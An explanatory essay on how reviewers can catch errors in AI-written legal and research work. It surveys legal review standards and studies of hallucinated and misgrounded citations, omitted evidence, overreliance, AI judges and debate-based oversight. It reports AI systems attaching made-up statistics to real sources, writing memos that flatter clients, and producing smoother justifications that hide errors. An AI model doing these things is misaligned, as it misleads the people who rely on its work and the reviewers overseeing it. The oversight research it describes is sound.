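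The SEC reconsidered the case and reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. The four years of extra proceedings gave the managers an explanation that the agency was willing to stand behind and a court could test. The proceedings would have been a waste if only the result mattered, because it didn't change.

Under *Gowran*, an appellate court can uphold a badly reasoned decision only if it knows the result is right, which means working out a valid reason for it. A reviewer who found the gap in the limitation memo could approve its conclusion on this basis only after doing the missing work of deciding whether the cracks had started the time limit.

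When courts review an agency's process, they also check for gaps in its explanation. The Writing Center at GULC notes that when an agency acts without a formal hearing, courts focus on its explanation and whether it can be "reasoned from the body of evidence". An appellate court may also send back a trial judge's discretionary decision if the record does not show the reasoning behind it. The limitation memo would have this problem even if its conclusion were correct.

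### Harmless error

Under the rule of harmless error, courts don't reverse a decision for mistakes that did not affect a party's substantial rights, which in most cases means mistakes that made no difference to the result. The rule combines the two kinds of review, because the court looks at the process to find an error, then considers whether the outcome would have been the same without it.

Suppose the homeowner received the inspection report on 3 May 2023, a week earlier than the memo says. By the memo's reasoning, the deadline would then move from 10 May to 3 May 2026. This error is harmless because the claim would still be in time, with 31 days to spare instead of 38. The step about the cracks, which the memo doesn't argue for, is more serious because it could make the claim late.

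Counting mistakes is therefore a poor way to judge a document. Here a source check would find only the harmless one.

Courts do not always need the same degree of certainty that an error was harmless. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the Supreme Court held that when a criminal trial violates the defendant's constitutional rights, the prosecution must usually show beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation did not contribute to the verdict. Courts are more forgiving of ordinary errors. A defendant who didn't object at trial generally has to show that the error did harm. This rule gives lawyers a reason to point out mistakes while the trial judge can still fix them easily.

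The harmless error rule also applies to agencies, so *Chenery* does not require courts to send back every decision with a flawed explanation. Sending a decision back makes sense when the agency had a real choice, but if the law allowed only one result, a better explanation could not have changed it.

### Whether the standards change results

Some judges doubt that the choice of standard matters much. Peters quotes Judge Richard Posner, who wrote that there are more verbal formulas for appellate review than "distinctions actually capable of being drawn." She also quotes a 1999 Supreme Court decision that compared clear error with substantial evidence, a similar standard for reviewing agencies. The justices had found no earlier case in which a court admitted that choosing one over the other would have changed the outcome.

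That comparison involved two neighbouring standards. Deference and de novo review differ much more, but in *Salve Regina* the Supreme Court conceded that even the choice between them usually doesn't affect the result. Often the law is clear and the trial judge has followed it, or the trial judge is so clearly wrong that the appellate court would reverse under any standard. The choice matters only when the appellate judges disagree with the trial judge but can't call the decision clearly wrong.

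The standard of review can decide the outcome of a case. The Supreme Court cited *In re McLinn*, in which a panel of appellate judges said it would affirm under a deferential standard and reverse under de novo review. In *Anderson*, Justice Powell wrote in a separate opinion that the factual issue "fairly could be decided for either party", so the teacher kept her award because of the standard of review.

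Courts also don't always follow the standards they announce. Peters collected more than 8,000 cases from California and Texas and argues that appellate courts routinely confuse, ignore or manipulate the standards. The Supreme Court noticed in *Urias-Orellana* that several appeals courts that claimed to decide legal questions de novo in asylum cases had sometimes deferred on the whole decision.

Comparing reversal rates can hide the effect of a standard of review, because lawyers know the standard before they appeal. Suppose 100 parties appeal under de novo review and 20 win. Under a deferential standard, perhaps only the 25 with the strongest arguments appeal, and 5 win. The reversal rate is 20% in both cases, although the deferential standard has prevented 15 reversals.

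Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying what happens when the standard changes. In *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011) found that how strictly appeals courts reviewed federal criminal sentences affected the sentences trial judges gave. They studied changes in the standard, such as when Congress tightened it in 2003 and the Supreme Court loosened it in 2005. This is better evidence than a comparison of reversal rates because it includes cases that nobody appealed. But other sentencing rules changed at about the same times, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the standard.

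Economists have also modelled why appeals can be a cheap way to find errors. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) starts from the idea that losing parties often know whether the court made a mistake. A party should appeal if

chance of winning the appeal × amount at stake > cost of appealing

Suppose 100,000 is at stake and an appeal costs 20,000. A party who lost because of a real error has a 60% chance of winning on appeal, which is worth 60,000, so it appeals. A party who lost for good reason has a 10% chance, worth 10,000, and does not. The appellate court then sees mostly cases with real errors and doesn't have to search for them. The model depends on a losing party who understands the case and has a reason to complain. A client who receives a favourable but mistaken memo lacks the knowledge to spot the mistake and has no reason to complain.

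Spitzer and Talley (2000) argue in *Judicial Auditing* that a higher court worried about honest mistakes by lower judges should review decisions for either side about equally. If it worries that the judges are biased, it should look harder at decisions that go in the direction of the bias. Likewise, if a firm's AI system tends to write memos that tell clients what they want to hear, reviewers should spend more time on the memos that say a claim is in time than on those that say it is late.

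## How many errors a source check leaves behind

The more errors a source check misses, the less a reviewer can rely on it. Researchers have measured some kinds of error well and others hardly at all. The table sorts errors into four kinds. The first three examples are changes to the limitation memo, and the last is the gap already in the memo.

| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
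| Invented source | The memo cites an inspection report that does not exist | Looking for the source |
| Misgrounded citation | The memo cites the real report for a finding that the cracks were harmless, which the report does not contain | Reading the source |
| Relevant evidence left out | The memo omits a 2022 letter in which an engineer warned the owner about the wall | Nothing in a source check |
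| Conclusion that does not follow | The memo counts three years from the report without asking whether the cracks had already started the period | Nothing in a source check |

A source check starts from the citations in the document. If a memo omits the engineer's letter, no citation leads the reviewer to it, so the memo can pass a perfect source check, just as the original memo does. The reviewer might find the letter by searching the owner's files, but that means redoing part of the research.

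The last two kinds of error are similar. Line 2 of the original memo mentions the cracks, but the memo leaves them out of the deadline calculation, so the error is in the reasoning. If the AI system had omitted line 2, the error would be missing evidence, and it would be harder to notice because nothing in the memo would mention cracks.

### Invented sources

Rao and colleagues found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that ten AI systems cited were apparently invented. Between 5% and 18% did not work, including real pages that had gone offline. Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with simpler search functions. Google's agent accounts for this gap. It invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, less than most of the simpler systems.

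Some of Rao and colleagues' estimates could be too high, because the Wayback Machine never copied some real pages, though they call the estimates conservative. They also tested 168,021 web addresses from answers to questions in 32 academic fields. The share that did not work ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

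Dead and invented links are also the easiest of these errors to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to less than 1% for the other two. A smaller model used the checker but kept proposing links that had already failed. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visits.

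Newer models do not necessarily invent fewer sources. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

### Misgrounded citations

In the best-known early study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and their co-authors (2025) tested commercial products that retrieve legal sources before answering. Vendors had marketed some of these products as free of hallucinations. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. That figure includes both incorrect and misgrounded answers, so it combines errors that a source check should catch with errors it could miss.

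LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a post on a legal research site, cautions that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. But the post also describes an April 2026 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, which the lawyer appears to have used after August 2025.

In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which retrieves the web pages that an AI system cites and tests whether they support each statement. They found that about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. In *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a search tool instead found up to three medical papers for each sentence after a model had written its answer. These papers fully supported about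 80% of GPT-4o's sentences and 61% of those by a small Llama model. Because the tool added the papers afterwards, these percentages don't measure whether the answers were based on them.

Onweller and colleagues have since tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked and 93.7% of the pages were on topic, but they supported only 47.7% of its claims. A reviewer who clicked the links and skimmed the pages would have approved most of the bad citations.

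Rasheed and colleagues explain that retrieval software usually looks for text similar to the query, so a search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" finds papers that mention both, including papers that found no effect. The same problem arises in law. *Is this Citation on Point?* notes that a case can share a claim's facts and legal vocabulary without supporting it.

Onweller and colleagues found that citations supported fewer of a model's claims when the model could use tools such as web search more often. As the number of permitted uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have many to combine.

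The scoring is strict. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the writer may have meant it only for the last sentence. The true rates of support may therefore be higher, but strict scoring can't easily explain why the measured rates fell as the models searched more.

Software cannot yet reliably replace reading the sources. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 looked for errors that researchers had inserted into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. It found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its alarms were correct, so a lawyer using it would spend more time on false alarms than on real errors.

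### Where research agents go wrong

A deep research system often divides its work among several AI agents. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through three such open-source systems. They started from a bad sentence in the report and compared it with the material the orchestrator had received. If the sentence matched, they checked the agent that had supplied the material in the same way, and kept moving back until they found where the error began.

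Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Agents that summarized one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences tested, but when AI-Q's searcher summarized several pages together, 62.0% of its sentences had a mistake. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 52.6% of those in MS-Agent's and all of those in TrajectoryKit's.

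Similar symptoms had different causes in AI-Q's and TrajectoryKit's reports. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that went beyond the material the agent had received. The rest were citation problems, such as supported claims with no citation. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, and the orchestrator often attached made-up statistics to real sources. A reviewer who knows only that a report has low citation recall can't tell whether it needs better citations or contains false claims.

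Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Each figure has a standard error of more than three percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The tracing study covered only 20 questions, and the automated method agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences.

Some of these systems also have an AI reviewer, but Rasheed and colleagues point out that it often sees only the evidence the writer used. If a searcher invents a fact and later agents copy it accurately, the report will match the notes, so the reviewer has to open the original page to find the error.

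### Evidence left out

The AI Scientist, which had misread its own results in a paper on training efficiency, also presented a standard technique called micro-batching as new. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to its simple keyword searches, which missed earlier work that used different terms. Every source in such a paper could be real and accurately cited even though the relevant earlier work is missing.

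In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring this kind of error in research agents. They tested nine search and research systems on 303 questions, 168 of them about debated subjects. They called an answer one-sided if it contained no statement for one of the two sides. They also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported.

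GPT-5's deep research agent left 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported, but 54.7% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. The other four deep research agents did worse on both measures, with 53.6% to 97.5% of relevant statements unsupported and 63.1% to 94.8% of debate answers one-sided. These figures date from August 2025 and depend on an AI judge whose decisions about support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

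One-sidedness is a rough measure of missing evidence. Some questions invite a one-sided answer, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and on some questions nearly all the good evidence is on one side. An answer also counts as balanced even if it has only one weak sentence for the other side. But GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question, so it could evidently find the evidence it left out of each.

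A test on legal questions gives clearer evidence, because its designers knew which passage each answer needed. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each based on one passage in a legal manual. They paired two language models with three search tools, then scored whether each answer was correct and whether the passages the model received supported it.

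With Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's search tool, 23 of the 100 answers were wrong but only 4 lacked support. Even if all 4 unsupported answers were wrong, a source check would have passed the other 19 wrong answers.

Most of these errors came from the search. OpenAI's tool found the right passage for 52 questions, while Kanon 2 found it for 86. With Kanon 2, the same language model gave only 5 wrong answers. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2, so an independent test of its advantage would be useful. Their potential conflict of interest matters less for the finding that supported answers can be wrong.

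### Conclusions that do not follow

*Legal RAG Bench* also has a category for reasoning errors, in which the model received the right passage and stayed within the evidence but answered wrongly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kanon 2, at most 5 in 100 answers fell into this category. This doesn't show that such errors are rare in legal work, because each question depended mainly on one passage, whereas the limitation memo has to combine a statute, a report and an owner's memory of some cracks.

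Tests that check one sentence at a time are bad at finding these errors. They usually skip inferences such as line 4 of the memo, and requiring a source for every inference would also fail valid deductions. Hirsch and colleagues' method has a related limit, because its category for unsupported claims can include both bad inferences and invented statistics.

*LexAgentHallu* has separate categories for invented sources, misapplied citations, omitted facts and invalid inferences. It tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on Chinese legal questions. Between 89% and 99% of the runs contained at least one error, and some reached the right answer for the wrong reason. These results can't show how often such errors occur in ordinary legal work, because the questions were chosen to be difficult. The study kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had each failed it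 four times.

The benchmark mainly divides errors into those of legal substance, which include false citations and omitted facts, and those of process, which include invalid inferences, memory errors and tool errors. In one setup, 90.0% of GPT-5.4's runs had an error of substance and 46.2% had an error of process. These categories also don't match the division between sources and reasoning, so neither percentage is the share that a source check would miss.

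Vals AI (2025), a company that evaluates AI products, scored answers to 200 American legal research questions separately for accuracy and citations. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total and citations for 40%, so a wrong answer with excellent citations could earn nearly half the marks. To show what a source check misses, researchers would need to report how many answers scored well on citations but badly on accuracy.

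### A trial of better sources and better analysis

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025, reports a randomized trial that helps separate sourcing from analysis. Law students used two AI tools. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, works through a problem at length before answering, but it had no legal database to draw on.

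The 127 students each did six assignments, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. They did two with each tool and two without AI, assigned at random. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

Both o1-preview, a reasoning model, and Vincent AI improved the overall quality of students' work on four of the six assignments. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of about 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent AI. The reasoning model also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. But the work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, while the work done with Vincent AI contained 3, about as many as the work students did without AI.

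A reviewer who checked only the sources would have preferred Vincent AI, but the graders saw larger improvements with o1-preview. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analysed a single document they had been given, a task in which finding sources matters little.

The difference in hallucinations is based on small numbers. If the two tools were equally likely to hallucinate and each hallucination occurred independently, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time. The tools also differed in other ways, since Vincent AI supplied ready-made prompts. Because the researchers graded the students' finished work, the trial doesn't show how many errors the tools made or how many the students corrected. The trial supports the narrower claim that sourcing and analysis can improve separately.

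### How to measure the remaining errors

No study described here gives the share of serious errors that would remain after a thorough source check. Researchers could measure it as follows:

1. They collect AI memos on ordinary questions from legal or medical practice, without selecting for difficulty. Experts answer the same questions without seeing the memos.
2. One team checks every citation and corrects or removes each claim that fails.
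3. A second team, which does not know what the first team changed, compares the memos with the experts' answers. It looks for missing evidence and steps that do not follow, and judges whether each error could change the conclusion.
4. The researchers calculate:

   memos that still have a serious error ÷ memos that had a serious error at the start

Suppose 100 of 400 memos have a serious error before the source check, and 60 of those still have one afterward. The check leaves 60% of the faulty memos uncorrected, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The second team should also record whether the remaining errors are omissions or bad inferences, since a better search tool might fix only the omissions.

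Parts of this design already exist. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students sorted errors in 480 AI answers about Vietnamese law into nine types, including omissions and faulty reasoning. Two students read each answer, and their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), annotators assessed the retrieval and selection of evidence separately from the factuality and completeness of the answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines errors both by claim and by answer, which matters because ten false claims could affect ten memos or only one.

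The experts will miss some errors too, and the researchers can estimate how many by having two of them review the same memos independently. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same, the estimated total is

30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

The two experts found 36 different errors between them, so they probably missed about 4. This assumes that an error one expert misses is no harder than average for the other to find. That is probably untrue when the error is leaving out evidence, because both experts may be unaware of that evidence. The true number of errors would then be higher.

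## Whether a reviewer who knows less can find a faulty step

A source check doesn't reveal omitted evidence or bad inferences, so someone has to read the argument to find them. Often that person could not have written it. Few experiments have tested whether such a reviewer can find a faulty step in a long piece of expert work. More have tested whether people can tell right AI answers from wrong ones, which is easier, and what kind of help they need to do it.

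### Reading the source or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each. An AI system had taken the answers from three articles about threatened animals, covering points such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers also had AI write plausible wrong answers and mixed them in so that about 30% were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw three passages that software had picked from it, and the third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

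| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (derived) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong (derived) | 11% | 9% | 21% |

The derived rows are approximate calculations from the published averages. Accepting a right answer raises both accuracy and acceptance. A wrong answer raises accuracy if the reviewer rejects it and acceptance if the reviewer accepts it. If 30% of the answers are wrong, then

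accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × share caught − 0.3 × (1 − share caught)

share caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation group, this gives 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.40. This is consistent with the researchers' own tests, which found that group significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the others.

Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong is called overreliance. It barely shows in the overall accuracy of the three groups, which did not differ significantly, because the people who read explanations almost never rejected a right answer. Overreliance would be even harder to see if the AI were more accurate. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and everyone had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been right 95% of the time and the article group 90%, but the explanation group would still have accepted more than twice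 as many wrong answers as the article group.

Reviewers were about equally confident in all three groups, so their confidence was not a useful warning sign. The explanation group rated its trust in the AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the article group, although the AI's answers were wrong equally often in both.

All three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a study's location. On lists and summaries, the people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with an explanation. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. To reject that answer, a reviewer has to know what the article as a whole found. Irons and colleagues compared the kinds of answer after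 seeing their main results, so the comparison needs repeating.

The experiment probably understates how useful explanations can be. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", so it acted more like an advocate than a reviewer. It still sometimes explained why an answer was wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and a professional might be more suspicious.

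### When people open the evidence

An explanation can also affect whether people look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict on whether it was true and how certain the system was. Participants could open two documents behind the verdict with one click on the same screen. They could then use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty.

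Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. But those who saw an explanation did not follow wrong verdicts significantly more often. The rate was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty.

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an explanation could not open the article. An explanation may do the most harm when it replaces the evidence, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

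A request for more research doesn't show that a reviewer has found an error, since participants in the study by Warren and colleagues also asked for more research on 27% of the correct verdicts. They may also have read more than people do at work. In earlier studies where AI answers linked to outside pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. If reviewers read more when the document is beside the claim, a company can increase source checking by displaying the two together.

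Some participants judged documents by how many statistics they contained, because the researchers had removed the names of the sources. That is a poor test, since one of the research agents that Hirsch and colleagues studied often attached made-up statistics to real sources.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on what makes people question AI answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

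Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better. A law firm could, for example, warn reviewers that its AI often skips the question of when a client ought to have known about a defect. The evidence for these warnings is still limited. Most of the experiments recorded only whether people relied on an answer, so they can't show whether someone who accepted a wrong answer checked it and missed the error or never doubted it.

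### Arguments that fail to expose wrong answers

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how well an AI's written justification helps a reader tell whether its answer is right. A rater, who can be a person or another AI, first judges the answer alone. A rater then judges it with the justification. The measure, balanced verifiability, is the average of four shares. Each is the share of correct verdicts that raters give with the justification, for one of these groups:

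- right answers that the rater judged correctly without it
- right answers that the rater misjudged without it
- wrong answers that the rater judged correctly without it
- wrong answers that the rater misjudged without it

If an AI is right on 90% of questions and a rater accepts everything, the rater's accuracy is 90%. But the four shares are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so balanced verifiability is 0.5, the same as for guessing. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, balanced verifiability would have revealed the overreliance that overall accuracy did not show.

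Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics. The students correctly judged 83.6% of the answers shown without a justification and 80.9% of those shown with one. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the gap is about 4 judgments out of 152 and could easily be chance. The students were good enough at mathematics to check most answers themselves, so they are a poor stand-in for a reviewer who knows less.

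AI raters that had to answer immediately resemble such a reviewer more closely. Their accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the justification. The researchers chose the questions so that these raters would misjudge about half the answers without help, which probably exaggerates the gain. Still, a justification can help a reader who would otherwise be guessing.

The larger part of the study used AI raters to compare seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability, and a small model, OLMo2-7B, often had the highest. The gap came mainly from wrong answers. Training can also lower verifiability within a single model. On school arithmetic, when raters had misjudged a small model's wrong answers without seeing its justification, they judged 72% of those answers correctly after seeing it. Once the model had been trained to write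 answers people prefer, that figure fell to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that smoother writing removes signs that an answer is wrong.

Better models may also make their mistakes on harder questions, where anyone would have more trouble spotting them. The sample of mistakes is also small, since a model that is right on 95% of a 200-question set gives only ten wrong answers, which the measure then splits into two groups. So the study shows that accuracy does not guarantee verifiability, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy reduces it.

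Changing the style of a justification did little to help. Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose, or in simpler language, and on school arithmetic all three versions lowered verifiability for every model tested. Making only the least confident answers sound uncertain worked no better than making every answer sound uncertain, because the models' confidence was often a poor indicator of whether they were wrong.

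Adding new information helped more. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. Verifiability rose by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09.

The limitation memo already has numbered lines, but they don't reveal its gap. If the lawyer asked for five memos and one counted the three years from the cracks, the disagreement would lead the lawyer to the missing step. Comparing the memos fails if all five rest on the same assumption.

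### Specialists as reviewers

Specialists can check an AI's work using knowledge that isn't on the page. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists use Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten checked its work by inspecting images, relying on what they knew about the tissue and its chemical markers. A program can run without errors and still draw cell boundaries in the wrong places, a mistake a biologist may see at once in the original image.

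Getting that image was often the hard part. The AI system produced 75 charts and pictures across the ten sessions, and the scientists could not zoom into or explore any of them. Four scientists opened their data in a separate image viewer, 17 times in all. One needed 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed. Eight of the ten scientists had trouble following what the system was doing while it ran, and one decided to stop it "because I don't know what it's doing". The study describes how the scientists checked the work, but it doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

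Expertise does not prevent overreliance. Hugie and colleagues describe a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI's estimate. The experts gave an inaccurate AI estimate more weight when it agreed with their initial error. Similarly, a lawyer who would have made the memo's mistake of counting the limitation period from the inspection report might take the memo as confirmation.

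Specialists may not have the time either. In a study of three radiology departments, also recounted by Hugie and colleagues, only one department's radiologists investigated the AI's recommendations and related them to their own reading of the images. This took considerable effort from people who were already busy. Radiologists in the other two departments left the AI's input out of their final decisions, so they avoided overreliance but gained nothing from the AI.

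Legal experts had to read closely to find the faults in AI-written judgments. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three language models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The written part asks candidates to decide a case and draft the judgment. The AI judgments at first seemed legally valid to the exam's official jury, and one juror said the best of them "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". On closer reading, the jury found nonexistent provisions, irrelevant precedents and contradictory reasoning.

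The jury gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet and 8 to the Polish model Bielik, all below the pass mark of 50. The jurors had more expertise than the models they were grading, and they still needed a second look. A reviewer without their training would have had less reason to look again.

### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer could supply knowledge that the human reviewer lacks. Karp and colleagues tested this by giving another model, GPT-4o, the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asking it to mark the same three judgments.

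| | Jury | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o passed all three judgments and hardly distinguished the best from the worst. Its marks differed most from the jury's on the use of legal provisions, where the jury gave every judgment 0 points and GPT-4o gave each 28 out of 30. It also scored the analysis of the facts about 20 points higher than the jury did. The marks for logic differed by only 3 to 9 points, partly because the AI's marking scheme gave that category much less weight. So GPT-4o missed both errors of reasoning and errors that a source check should catch.

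The test covers three scripts and one marker, and GPT-4o was not the strongest model even in 2025. The test shows that giving an AI reviewer the right answer did not make it a good examiner, but it is weak evidence of what current models would do.

In mathematics, AI reviewers have become good at finding the first wrong step. The score on ProcessBench, the test that Fan and colleagues used, combines two rates:

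score = 2 × E × C ÷ (E + C)

E is the share of faulty solutions in which the reviewer finds the exact step where the error begins, and C is the share of correct solutions it passes. A reviewer that approves everything has E = 0 and scores 0. One that locates 75% of the errors and passes 95% of the correct solutions scores about 84%, which is about what Fan and colleagues' small model scored.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from strong models' answers to recent, open-ended mathematics problems. People spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. Of the 29 AI checkers tested, most open-weight models did worse than the closed models.

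Results from *MedPRMBench* and from Fan and colleagues' tests on AI agents showed that these reviewers are worse at finding omissions, like the gap in the limitation memo.

### Judging research proposals

Some expert judgments have no identifiable faulty step. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

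With 92 pairs, someone guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was at the edge of that range. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Skill at other work may not carry over to this test.

The researchers also found the task hard. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they had talked in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the judgments they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised agreement to 77%. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to compare the models, which had not discussed the proposals, with pairs of researchers who had.

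The gain from discussion may be the more useful finding for a firm that wants a second opinion on a judgment call. Some researchers had misread a proposal, and talking to a colleague revealed the mistake. Others disagreed about whether a technique would work, which rereading cannot settle.

Tests of research judgment are easier to build when a clear measurement, such as an experiment's result, can supply the answer. In the discussion of *TASTE*, the same author said it was uncertain how well skill on such tests would carry over to research that is hard to verify. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, labelled with peer reviewers' scores for soundness. Judging soundness is closer to checking whether a step follows than stating a preference is.

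### Debate with verified quotations

Another approach has one debater defend the AI's answer to the reviewer and another argue against it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had two people who had read a short story argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could show the judge quotations that software had matched to the text.

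The software does part of the source check by preventing either debater from inventing a quotation. It can't determine whether a real quotation supports the argument, but the opponent has a reason to point out when one doesn't, for example by quoting the next sentence. The judge then has to compare two readings of a few passages, which is easier than finding the flaw alone.

If the limitation memo went through such a debate, a debater for the builder could quote the inspection report on the 2021 cracks and the statute on what the owner "ought to have known", both of which the memo already cites. The lawyer would then see the gap without having to find it alone.

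Judges in the study chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, but 74% of the time after hearing from only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. More skilled debaters made debates more accurate but one-sided arguments more misleading. This fits what Irons and colleagues later found about AI explanations.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, and 60% with neither the story nor a debate. Weaker AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

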